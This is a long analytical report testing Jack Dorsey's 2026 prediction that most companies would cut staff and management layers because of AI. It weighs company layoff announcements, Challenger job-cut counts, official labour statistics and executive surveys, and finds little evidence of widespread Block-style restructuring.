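Attrition is too slow to meet Dorsey's deadline, though. A bank that lost 10% of its employees each year and replaced none of them would shrink by 19% in two years (1 − 0.9²), just short of a fifth. In practice it would have to replace some, because it needs people in its branches and enough compliance staff to satisfy its regulators. An American bank that had quietly frozen hiring on 26 February 2026 would therefore be well short of the one-fifth threshold a year later, unless its staff were leaving unusually fast.

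Unions and experts interviewed in *Australian Companies Face 'AI Washing' Claims After Wave of Job Cuts, Offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) say that large Australian companies increasingly cite AI as they cut jobs and move work abroad. A company that dismisses 500 people in Sydney and hires 500 elsewhere at lower pay has reduced its wage bill, but it has the same number of employees and probably the same layers of management. An outsider who sees only the Australian layoff could mistake it for the kind of change Dorsey predicted.

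Some bankers still expect AI to have very large effects. *ANZ CEO Matos Warns of Global Jobs Crisis Without AI Rules* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Nuno Matos, chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ, called in November for global rules to manage AI's impact on jobs. His warning suggests that he agrees with Dorsey about how much work AI could displace, but we can't infer from it whether or when ANZ will become much smaller and flatter.

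### Procter & Gamble and the insurers

In November, consumer goods companies and insurers became prominent among the American employers that cited AI for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, keeps a widely used count of announced job cuts. He said that these companies were connecting AI and automation with "long-term plans for how the work gets done", and gave Procter & Gamble and Allstate as examples.

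Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes Pampers nappies and Tide detergent, said at an investor event on 19 November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030. Product supply covers making goods and moving them to shops. Luc Reynaert, who runs it, said that it was becoming more automated and that success depended on workers who could "scale and optimize these technologies", according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). He expected annual productivity savings of $1.8 billion by the end of the decade, partly from the job cuts. The cuts are part of a wider programme to save up to $10 billion over four financial years, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026).

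P&G had previously put the number of employees in these areas at 52,000, across 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The plan would therefore remove about 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, although contractors make the figure uncertain. P&G had about 108,000 employees in total in mid-2024, so the cut would be roughly 10% to 15% of its staff. Its sales were growing at the time, up 4% on a year earlier in the three months to the end of September, excluding the effects of acquisitions and exchange rates.

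P&G meets the attribution part of the four-part test because automation counts as well as AI. But manufacturers have been replacing people with machines for generations, and P&G had been working on this supply-chain programme for several years. Dorsey's argument was about office work and the newest AI models, so a more automated warehouse is weak evidence of whether he was right.

An older P&G plan is closer to what Dorsey predicted. In June 2025, eight months before his prediction, the company said it would cut about 7,000 office jobs, 15% of its staff outside manufacturing, over two years. CFO Brew's *Procter & Gamble to cut 15% of nonmanufacturing workforce* (2025) reported that the company wanted smaller teams and broader jobs. P&G (2025) told investors that this was "not a new approach" and that it was speeding up its existing strategy.

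Allstate, a large American home and car insurer, cited AI as a factor in its cuts. It was working on AI projects to become more efficient and planned to reduce its staff, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026) reported earlier in November that the company was also preparing an AI assistant that would act for individual customers. Six months before, Tom Wilson, the chief executive, argued in an interview that company bosses should use AI to create more jobs (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Why Allstate's Tom Wilson thinks CEOs should create more jobs with AI*). He could hold that view and still cut some kinds of work, but he had not clearly adopted Dorsey's position.

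American insurers are losing jobs, but the decline began before Dorsey's letter. Their payrolls fell for the 13th month in a row in November 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*), so the run began in November 2025. By early October 2026, the industry had lost more jobs than it did between 2008 and 2011 (Sellers, 2026, *Insurance job losses now worse than the financial crisis*).

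By the end of February, Reuters' table already had ten companies from outside technology. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe attributing sizable cuts to AI as a trend previously limited to technology companies. The ten included the banks Mizuho, SEB and Danske Bank, the sportswear company Nike, the chemicals company Dow, which cut 4,500 jobs (13% of its staff), and the German insurer Allianz, which planned to replace manual work with AI in its travel insurance division. Only HSBC and Standard Chartered joined them from March to 21 May.

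On this evidence, the spread to other industries did not speed up in the first three months after Dorsey's forecast. The comparison is rough because many companies announce restructuring with their annual results in January and February. November's announcements may be the start of a second wave, but one month isn't enough to tell.

### Plans that run past the deadline

Block began dismissing people the same day it told staff about the cut, and Coinbase also made its cut in a single round. Standard Chartered and P&G have until 2030 to complete theirs, and PayPal has until 2028 or 2029. If these three companies reduce their staff at an even pace, most of the jobs they plan to cut will still exist when the prediction year ends on 26 February 2027. By then, Standard Chartered would have cut about 2% of its total staff, P&G less than 1%, and PayPal between 5% and 8%.

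There is a reasonable case for counting such plans anyway. Dorsey predicted that companies would reach a conclusion within a year, and a bank that publicly commits to replacing thousands of people with technology has reached a similar one. The four-part test also accepts announced plans for layers of management.

However, Dorsey predicted that companies would both reach Block's conclusion and make the changes within the year. Consultations like those at Block usually take months, and counting cuts once they are announced allows for that, but consultations don't explain a delay until 2030. Block itself aimed to remove management layers by the end of 2026.

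A distant target is also easier to abandon. Meta dropped the second half of a restructuring within four months, even though it was due the same year. By 2030, Standard Chartered or P&G may have a different chief executive, AI tools may be much better or more expensive than expected, and a recession could force deeper cuts largely unrelated to AI. Standard Chartered did not say how many jobs it would cut each year, as The Next Web noted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is on schedule.

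These multi-year plans therefore support Dorsey's prediction that other companies would reach the same conclusion, but not that they would make similar structural changes within a year. A long timetable suggests some disagreement with Dorsey, who preferred one large cut. A company that spreads its cuts over four years presumably thinks it can manage the effect on morale, or that the technology isn't yet ready to do the work.

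Even if every plan counted in full on the day it was announced, none of these companies would clearly have cut more than a fifth of its staff. PayPal comes closest, at about 20%. P&G's figure of 20% to 30% applies to only about half of the company.

The grocer Kroger said in October that it would cut 37% of its corporate jobs over three years, almost the same percentage as Block (Kang, 2026, *Kroger Plans to Slash 37% of Corporate Jobs in Next Three Years*). But most Kroger employees work in its shops and warehouses, so its total workforce will shrink much less. Kroger presented the cut as a way to simplify its operations and compete better, and did not attribute it to AI as Dorsey did. The Italian insurer Generali gave a similar explanation the same month for cutting about 9% of its staff in Germany (Vanuzzo and Sirletti, 2026, *Generali to Cut 9% of Workforce in Germany, Streamline Structure*).

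### How these companies score

The table gives each cut as a share of the whole company where possible. The third column is based on the assumption that companies with multi-year plans cut jobs at an even pace.

| Company | Planned cut, as a share of all staff | Cut by 26 February 2027 | Size | Growth | Attribution | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PayPal | About 20% in two to three years | 5% to 8% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
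| Intuit | About 17% | About 17% | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Coinbase | 14% | 14% | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| P&G | Roughly 10% to 15% by 2030 | Under 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Standard Chartered | Just under 10% by 2030 | About 2% | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| HSBC | About 10%, under consideration | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Allstate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
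| Kroger | 37% of corporate jobs in three years | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |

No company passes all four parts. PayPal passes three, and its two-stage plan looks more like Dorsey's than anything the banks announced. It would be borderline on size if it completed the plan before the end of February, but its own timetable makes that very unlikely.

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would help Dorsey's prediction less here than it did among the software companies. Coinbase's cuts would be large enough, but the falling crypto market would still count against including it. PayPal would have to make at least half of its cuts in the first ten months to qualify. Intuit is the most likely to qualify under the lower threshold, if it was both growing and removing levels of management.

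### Industries with few or no such announcements

Much of the economy is missing from these lists. Reuters' table has 28 entries, and none is a hospital group, a builder, a hotel or restaurant chain, an airline or an energy company. Some of these industries cut jobs for other reasons. Health care companies announced over 7,000 cuts in November, which *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) links to changes to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Charities and other non-profits cut more than 4,600 jobs, which Challenger attributed to tighter funding.

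This pattern makes sense if AI mainly affects office work. A language model can't lay bricks or change a patient's dressing, and Dorsey's argument about managers who relay information applies only to part of a hospital or a building firm. Such companies could still shrink their head offices, as Kroger is doing, but if most employees work on wards or building sites, even a drastic cut there would barely reduce the total workforce.

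The gap is a serious problem for the prediction because technology and finance have too few companies to make up a majority. The S&P 500 includes roughly 70 information technology companies and 75 financial ones. If all of them had copied Block, a majority would still require more than 100 others, mostly from health care, manufacturing, energy, retail and similar industries.

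## What layoff counts and job statistics show

If most companies were following Block, the effect should appear in national figures as well as in lists of company announcements. In the United States, counts of announced layoffs include the reasons employers give but miss anything companies don't announce, while official job statistics cover nearly every employer without recording reasons.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

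The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. According to a guide to the figures by CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

The count covers planned cuts, which may happen much later. If an employer announces a cut spread over several years, Challenger records the whole figure at once. It also assigns the jobs to the company's headquarters state unless the announcement specifies otherwise, as it explained in its *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025). CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition and leaves out jobs that a company cuts in small batches. Some announced cuts are unfilled posts, and CME Group adds that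 some never happen.

Challenger records the reason an employer gives for a cut and doesn't check whether it is true. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. In its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), it counted Visa's 7% job reduction under AI because the company had announced it as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put those posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which it uses when a company gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

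Each cut is counted under a single reason, since the figures for the separate reasons add up exactly to the monthly total. If a company blames both AI and weak sales, its whole cut is therefore counted under one or the other, which could make the AI figure too high or too low.

The choice of category also affects how fast AI layoffs seem to have grown. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld, and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, a rise of 160%. In 2025 Challenger put another 20,219 cuts under technological updates, which include automation, but it put fewer than 1,400 there in the first seven months of 2026. Combining the two categories reduces the rise to about 90%. That is still large, but part of the 160% rise may come from companies being more willing to use the word "AI".

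### AI-attributed cuts month by month

The table gives Challenger's figures for 2026. September's total and the AI figures for January and September come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

| Month | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
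| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In March, AI became the most cited reason for job cuts for the first time, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), and it stayed in first place until July. The *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) lists May's figure as the highest since tracking began, and the *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) shows AI dropping to fourth place in August. September's total for layoffs of all kinds was the lowest for that month since 2022 (Bramwell, *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest Job Cuts for a September Since 2022*, 2026), and October's was the lowest for that month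 since 2023 (Bramwell, *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*, 2026). In November, employers cited AI for more than 16 times as many cuts as in October, but economic conditions remained the leading reason, with 25,107 cuts.

Most of the year's AI-attributed cuts came after Dorsey's letter. Employers announced 12,304 in January and February, then 130,089 from March to November, or about 14,450 a month. That monthly rate is roughly three times the 2025 average of 4,570. This increase is the best support in the national figures for the loose reading of his forecast, that he meant only that cuts like Block's would become common.

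The cuts did not keep rising, though. More than three-quarters of those made after February came between March and July, and August, September and October together had less than a quarter as many as May. If competition were forcing one company after another to follow Block, the cuts would probably have risen more steadily.

A few large announcements also strongly affect the monthly figures. Block's own cut of more than 4,000 jobs would account for most of February's AI total, if Challenger counted it that month. The computer maker Dell accounted for most of March's technology cuts, according to Challenger's *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), which relied on the company's annual filing. Dell's workforce had fallen from 108,000 to 97,000 over 2025 and early 2026, so those jobs had largely gone before Dorsey made his prediction. It is unclear whether Challenger attributed them to AI, but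 if it did, they made up most of the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI in March.

November's rebound may be due mainly to Procter & Gamble's plan to cut roughly 10,400 to 15,600 product-supply jobs by 2030. Employers in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer products companies across the country announced 16,807, according to Blumenfeld. Challenger therefore seems to have counted close to the upper figure for P&G's plan. If it attributed the whole plan to AI, P&G accounts for at least half of November's AI-attributed cuts and perhaps three-quarters. Many of the P&G jobs are outside the United States.

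### Fewer layoffs overall

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November and cited AI for about a fifth of them. The total was down 41% from 1,170,821 in the same months a year earlier and was the lowest for that period since 2023. Such a low total would be very unlikely if most companies were halving their staff, or even cutting a fifth of it.

The 41% fall overstates the improvement because the federal government was cutting jobs on a huge scale in 2025. Government employers had announced 307,638 cuts by October of that year, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* (2025). They announced 23,794 in the first eleven months of 2026. Outside government, announced cuts fell by about 22%. Through August, that fall was 15%, according to Challenger's *August Challenger Report* (2026).

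The decline in other layoffs also raised AI's share. Outside government, cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about 35%. If they had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI-attributed cuts would have made up about 15% of non-government cuts instead of 21%.

Hiring plans rose 36% over the same period, to 678,188. About 72% of these were for seasonal jobs, Human Resources Director reported, and in November the postal service and the delivery company DHL accounted for 17,000 of the 22,884 planned hires. Excluding seasonal work, employers had announced plans for about 190,000 jobs this year. That is far below the number of cuts, but it is weak evidence of whether companies are shrinking, because most hire without announcing it. In August, Andy Challenger said the demand was for "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen", in industries such as aerospace and energy. This fits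 the idea that AI mainly affects office jobs, though aerospace and energy have many other reasons to hire.

### Technology, FinTech and insurance

Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, 26% of the total and 16% more than a year earlier. At the end of July, their cuts had been 67% above the previous year's. But from August to November, they announced 29,427, less than half of the 64,285 announced in the same four months of 2025. These companies had the earliest access to good coding tools, so the slowdown is surprising if Dorsey was right about the trend. Companies may have been adjusting to the cuts they made in the spring, or waiting until their annual results in January and February to announce more.

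FinTech companies, which provide financial services through software, announced 15,034 cuts, up 254%. In May they announced 5,731 and cited AI for many of them. PayPal's planned cut of about 4,760 jobs and Coinbase's of about 680 would account for nearly all of the May total, which suggests that Challenger counted PayPal's two-to-three-year plan in full. Challenger seems to have put Block in another category, probably technology, because FinTech had only 110 cuts in February.

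Insurers announced 13,921 job cuts, up 133%. They announced 5,711 of these in November, the most in any month on record. The previous high was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

The percentage increases for FinTech and insurance are large because both industries started from low totals. Together they announced fewer than 29,000 cuts, about 4% of the national figure. In health care, a much larger employer, Challenger had recorded only one round of AI-attributed layoffs as of July since it began tracking AI as a reason. That round cut 39 jobs at a California company that offers medical appointments online.

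### Why other trackers give different totals

Layoffs.fyi, which the entrepreneur Roger Lee started in 2020, and TrueUp, a job-search site for technology workers, both track layoffs at technology companies around the world. They count layoffs whether or not the company mentions AI. Their totals can include job losses at a games studio that closes because its games sold poorly, but generally leave out AI-attributed cuts at a bank. The trackers are useful for following the technology industry but are a poor measure of how many jobs companies have cut because of AI.

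Lists of AI layoffs are more useful for checking Dorsey's prediction. By 2 October, Duarte had found 172,871 job cuts at 37 companies around the world. Challenger's AI total at the end of September was 120,136, about 30% lower, even though it wasn't restricted to well-known companies. The totals differ partly because Challenger counts employers based in the United States. Duarte also lists HSBC among the companies whose AI layoffs affected at least 10,000 people, although the bank was only considering cutting 20,000 jobs. If he included all of them, they make up about 12% of his total for the year.

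The two counts differ even more on the trend, with Duarte's suggesting a much smaller percentage rise in AI layoffs after Dorsey's letter than Challenger's. Duarte has 150,606 AI-related cuts for 2025, almost three times Challenger's figure, so his 2026 total was only 15% higher with three months to go. At the same pace, it would reach about 230,000 by the end of the year, roughly 50% more than in 2025.

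Counts of AI layoffs depend heavily on how explicitly a company must blame AI to be included. Duarte includes 11,000 cuts that the consulting firm Accenture made in September 2025, and quotes its chief executive, Julie Sweet, on dismissing people it could not realistically retrain. A stricter compiler might classify those cuts as a change in skills. Founder Reports includes a company only if the company itself has tied its cuts to AI, automation or the "AI era", but its table combines different periods and kinds of cut. The largest entry is a 2023 plan by the British telecoms company BT to cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030, of which BT's former chief executive attributed only about 10,000 to digitization, automation and AI. Another entry is for 700 customer-service jobs at the payments company Klarna, which later started rehiring.

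All of these trackers count jobs, but Dorsey predicted what most companies would do. More than 60% of the people on Duarte's list worked for companies with over 100,000 employees. Ten very large employers can produce a large total by each cutting a few per cent of their staff, even if none of them restructures as Block did.

### Payrolls, unemployment and ordinary layoffs

The official figures for November were weak but not alarming. American employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4% from October's 4.1%, the figure given in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The job total comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two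 can move in different directions. Unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work.

The job total is a net figure, so it can fall by 6,000 when hundreds of thousands of people lose jobs and almost as many find them. It doesn't record why anyone was hired or dismissed, so the stall in November isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI is destroying jobs.

Another official survey, of job openings and labour turnover, counts layoffs and dismissals of every size and for every reason. It recorded about 1.7 million in a typical month of 2025, equal to a little over 1% of jobs. At that rate, there would be almost 19 million in eleven months. The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts are less than 1% of that total, and May's record is a little over 2% of a typical month's layoffs. The number of cuts attributed to AI could double with little visible effect on the overall layoff rate.

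Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, said of the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quoted her in October, before the November rebound. Her remark describes the totals fairly, but they are too coarse to rule out serious effects on particular occupations.

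### Would a majority be visible?

A rough calculation converts Dorsey's claim about companies into a number of jobs that can be compared with these figures. American private employers have roughly 135 million people on their payrolls. If firms with half of those jobs each cut 10% of their staff, they would eliminate about 6.75 million jobs. A 10% cut is half the threshold in the four-part test and about a quarter of the share that Block cut.

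Challenger's count of 142,393 announced AI-attributed job cuts is about 2% of 6.75 million. Employers would have had to announce 47 times as many to reach that figure. If the same firms had each cut a fifth of their staff, enough to pass the test on size, they would have cut 13.5 million jobs, 95 times Challenger's count.

The gap is smaller if Dorsey meant large listed companies. If 251 companies in the S&P 500, a bare majority, averaged 20,000 employees and each cut a fifth of its workforce, about 1 million jobs would go, seven times Challenger's figure. The 20,000 average is an assumption, some of those jobs would be abroad, and the prediction year had nearly three months left. But Challenger's figure includes cuts at companies outside the index, cuts from before Dorsey's letter and plans that run to 2030, so the comparison is generous to his prediction.

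Attrition is probably the most important thing this check misses. In 2025, nearly twice as many Americans quit their jobs each month as lost them, so companies could have shrunk considerably without layoffs. But if attrition had removed 6.75 million jobs, nothing had replaced them, and the people affected had kept looking for work, the official unemployment rate would have risen by around four percentage points, given a labour force of about 170 million. Instead it was 4% in November.

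Smaller or newer companies could hide some of the losses by hiring people whom large companies let go. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) makes the related point that automation, computers and the internet destroyed many millions of jobs over several decades and created many more. But for most companies to have restructured without much effect on unemployment, other employers would have had to create millions of jobs in only about nine months.

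A company can also hire more slowly than it would have without AI. This could hurt people looking for work, but neither Challenger nor the official layoff figures would count it as job losses. Slower hiring alone wouldn't fulfil Dorsey's prediction either, because a company that grows by 2% instead of 5% hasn't become smaller. Conversely, Challenger counts a layoff in full even if the company hires replacements and ends the year with as many employees as before.

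Cuts abroad could make Challenger's figure too low or too high for testing Dorsey's prediction. He didn't limit the prediction to the United States, and the count leaves out companies based elsewhere, such as Standard Chartered. But it also seems to include P&G's jobs in other countries. None of these errors looks large enough to raise the count from 142,393 to several million.

### Looking for smaller effects

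Economists can detect changes that don't show up in national totals by comparing workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that uses records of millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll processing company. According to Founder Reports, its main result is that employment has fallen by about 13% since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, such as software development, customer service and accounting. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew by 6% to 9%.

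The researchers explain the decline in entry-level hiring by saying that AI is good at "codified knowledge", which people learn at school and apply to routine tasks, while experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who ran the study, called the decline the fastest and broadest workplace change he had seen, apart from the move to remote work in the pandemic.

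The comparison between age groups is useful because a slump in demand for software, for example, should affect programmers of all ages. But it doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because in late 2022 interest rates were also rising quickly and technology companies were ending a long hiring boom. When a company stops hiring, young people suffer first, whether or not the company uses AI, since they are the ones applying for a first job.

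CFi.CN reported in December 2026 that several more recent studies had also found no mass unemployment from AI so far. The studies did find relatively high layoff rates at large companies that had adopted AI, and larger effects on people early in their careers. The finding about large companies matters for Dorsey's forecast because he most plausibly had those companies in mind. But a higher layoff rate could mean cutting 3% of staff instead of 2%, which is far less than Block cut.

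The change in the Stanford results also differs from the one Dorsey predicted. He wanted to remove layers of management, and managers are mostly experienced workers, whose employment held up in the ADP records. The study appeared before Dorsey's letter, so it can't show whether that changed in 2026. If restructuring like Block's is spreading through large companies, payroll records from after February should show job losses among workers in their thirties, forties and fifties, not only among people entering the workforce.

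## What companies say when surveyed

Surveys can test Dorsey's claim about a "majority" of companies more directly than layoff lists or payroll records can, because they also include companies that haven't cut anyone. In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, very few companies reported that AI had already led them to cut jobs. But in several polls about the future, most respondents expected cuts.

### Where companies stood in February 2026

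The best evidence available when Dorsey made his forecast was a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports the results of the survey, which put the same questions to four existing panels of businesses. Central banks, including the Bank of England, run three of the panels. Angelo compared Dorsey's forecast with the survey in his article on Block.

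Respondents estimated how AI had affected employment at their own firm over the past three years and how it would affect it over the next three. For each period they chose one of five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a fall of less than 5%, or a larger fall. More than 90% reported no effect over the past three years. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia. Some of the rest said AI had added jobs, so fewer than one firm in ten reported losing jobs because of it.

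Executives expected more change in the next three years, though 63% still predicted no effect on employment. 18% expected a small fall, and 8% expected a fall of more than 5%. On average, executives expected employment to fall by 0.7% across the four countries, by 1.2% in the United States and by 1.4% in Britain.

Yotzov and colleagues calculated these averages by treating every expected fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, which would understate a planned cut as large as Block's 40%. But even if the 8% of firms in this group had all been planning to cut 40%, the average would have been only about −3.3%. At most 8% of the firms surveyed expected AI to bring about a cut like Block's within three years, whereas Dorsey predicted that most companies would make one within a year.

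Dorsey could fairly reply that the executives answered too early. He dated the important improvement in AI models to December 2025, and the American executives answered in November. He also said most companies were late to see what was coming, so he would have expected them to predict little change. The survey doesn't refute his forecast, but it shows how many companies would have had to change their minds for it to come true.

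The US Census Bureau surveyed a much larger group, including many small businesses, between November 2025 and February 2026. It asked how "the use of Artificial Intelligence" had affected "this business's total employment" in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.0% said AI had reduced employment, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 95.7% said it had made no difference.

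These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI. When the bureau first asked the question two years earlier, 5.4% reported an increase or a decrease, although only about 5% of firms used AI. If so, about 0.4% of all firms had fewer jobs because of AI, since about 18% of firms used it by late 2025.

Of the firms that used AI, 64% told the bureau they had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, and 15% said they had built new workflows.

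### The surveys since February

The most useful survey since Dorsey's letter comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In August 2026, it asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how AI had changed their workforces over the previous six months, almost exactly the first half of the year Dorsey's prediction covers. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of service firms using AI had laid people off because of it, up from 1% a year earlier. No manufacturers had. Since 61% of service firms used AI, about 2.4% of all service firms in the survey had made such layoffs.

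The rise from 1% to 4% is in the direction Dorsey predicted, but at that pace it would take many years to reach a majority. These firms more often retrained employees or changed their hiring than laid people off. Just over a third of the service firms using AI had retrained employees, while about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have and 13% had hired more. The typical firm wasn't in a position to restructure around AI, since the median share of workers using it was 17% at service firms that had adopted it and 7% at manufacturers.

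The same survey offers a rough check on whether companies carry out the AI layoffs they expect. In August 2025, 13% of service firms expected to make some within six months, according to *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025). The 4% that reported layoffs a year later is less than a third of that. The forecast ran to about February 2026 and the later answers cover the six months after that, so some firms may have made their cuts before the later period began, or put them off. Still, if AI layoffs had been spreading as fast as these firms expected, the later figure should have been higher.

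Other surveys of executives in 2026 also suggest small changes. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that companies expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to lose more routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add technical jobs. Dorsey, by contrast, wanted to remove layers of management. AI adoption was widespread but limited, and most firms mainly paid for subscriptions.

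Yotzov and colleagues revised their paper in October. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that 78% of firms in the new version use AI, up from 69%, and that executives still estimate that its net effect on jobs over the past three years was close to zero. The share of firms that expect AI to increase or reduce their employment rose slightly, from 37% in the earlier version to more than 40%.

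According to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), the Federal Reserve's October field report on the economy describes signs of AI-related job losses in five of the system's 12 districts. The report collects accounts from local businesses and other contacts, and a few accounts can be enough for a district to be included, so the district count doesn't show what share of companies have cut jobs.

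### Counting firms or counting employees

A survey can give very different answers depending on whether each firm counts equally or in proportion to its staff. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but have only 26.6% of the jobs, according to TechInformed.

Suppose that 60% of firms with 50 or more employees copied Block and no smaller firms did. The share of firms that restructured would be 3% if each firm counts equally (0.05 × 60%) and 44% if firms are weighted by number of employees (0.734 × 60%). Dorsey would have been right about most of the larger firms, but a headline based on the first method would report that 97% of companies had not restructured.

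Averages can mislead for the same reason. In a mid-2026 German business survey described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the median firm had 38 employees, but the mean was 172.9 because a few very large firms raised it. According to the *AI Survey Appendix* by Baslandze and colleagues, many of their main results are unweighted and describe the average firm in the sample. To estimate effects on the whole economy, they adjust for the mix of industries and firm sizes, then weight each firm by its share of employment.

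The Census Bureau's 2% doesn't seem to hide widespread restructuring at large companies. Tabarrok found essentially the same result when he weighted the answers by employment, and the answers were similar for firms of different sizes. Weighting raises the measured rate of AI use in the Census data from 18% to 32%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Larger firms were more likely to use AI, but last winter they were not noticeably more likely to report that it had reduced their staff.

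Company accounts offer a separate way to test the prediction. Charts by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, show that revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500, according to Orrell's summary. A company that cuts a fifth of its staff and keeps its sales steady raises its revenue per worker by 25% (1/0.8). If most of the 493 had done that, their revenue per worker would not have stayed flat. However, companies usually report their headcount once a year, so the charts could miss many of the cuts made since the spring.

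### Polls in which most companies expect cuts

In some polls, a majority of executives expect AI to reduce headcount. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 825 senior executives, and 99% of the chief executives among them expected AI to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). In Britain, Deloitte reported in October that 52% of chief financial officers expected to cut headcount because of AI. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) describes many large businesses as ready to do so over the next year.

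Two American polls asked about layoffs for any reason. ResumeTemplates, a CV-template website, commissioned a November poll of 1,000 managers at companies with more than 100 employees. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reports that 56% of them expected their employer to cut staff between January and June 2027. In a poll by LHH, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, 69% of 600 human-resources and business leaders expected layoffs within 12 months.

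The table sets these forecasts beside what companies said had already happened. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Who answered | When | Said AI had reduced jobs | Expected cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Under 10%, in three years | 26% because of AI, within three years |
| US businesses, Census Bureau survey | November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.0%, in six months | – |
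| Service firms around New York | August 2025 | 1% had laid people off | 13% because of AI, within six months |
| Service firms around New York that use AI | August 2026 | 4% had laid people off, in six months | – |
| Manufacturers around New York that use AI | August 2026 | None had laid people off, in six months | – |
| Chief executives, Mercer | Published by June 2026 | – | 99% because of AI, within two years |
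| British finance chiefs, Deloitte | Published October 2026 | – | 52% because of AI, over the next year |
| 1,000 US managers, ResumeTemplates | November 2026 | – | 56% for any reason, January to June 2027 |
| 600 US human-resources and business leaders, LHH | Published by November 2026 | – | 69% for any reason, within 12 months |

Timing explains part of the gap, since a company can expect to cut jobs in 2027 without having cut any in 2026. But the forecasts also differ greatly. Only 26% of the executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce their workforce within three years.

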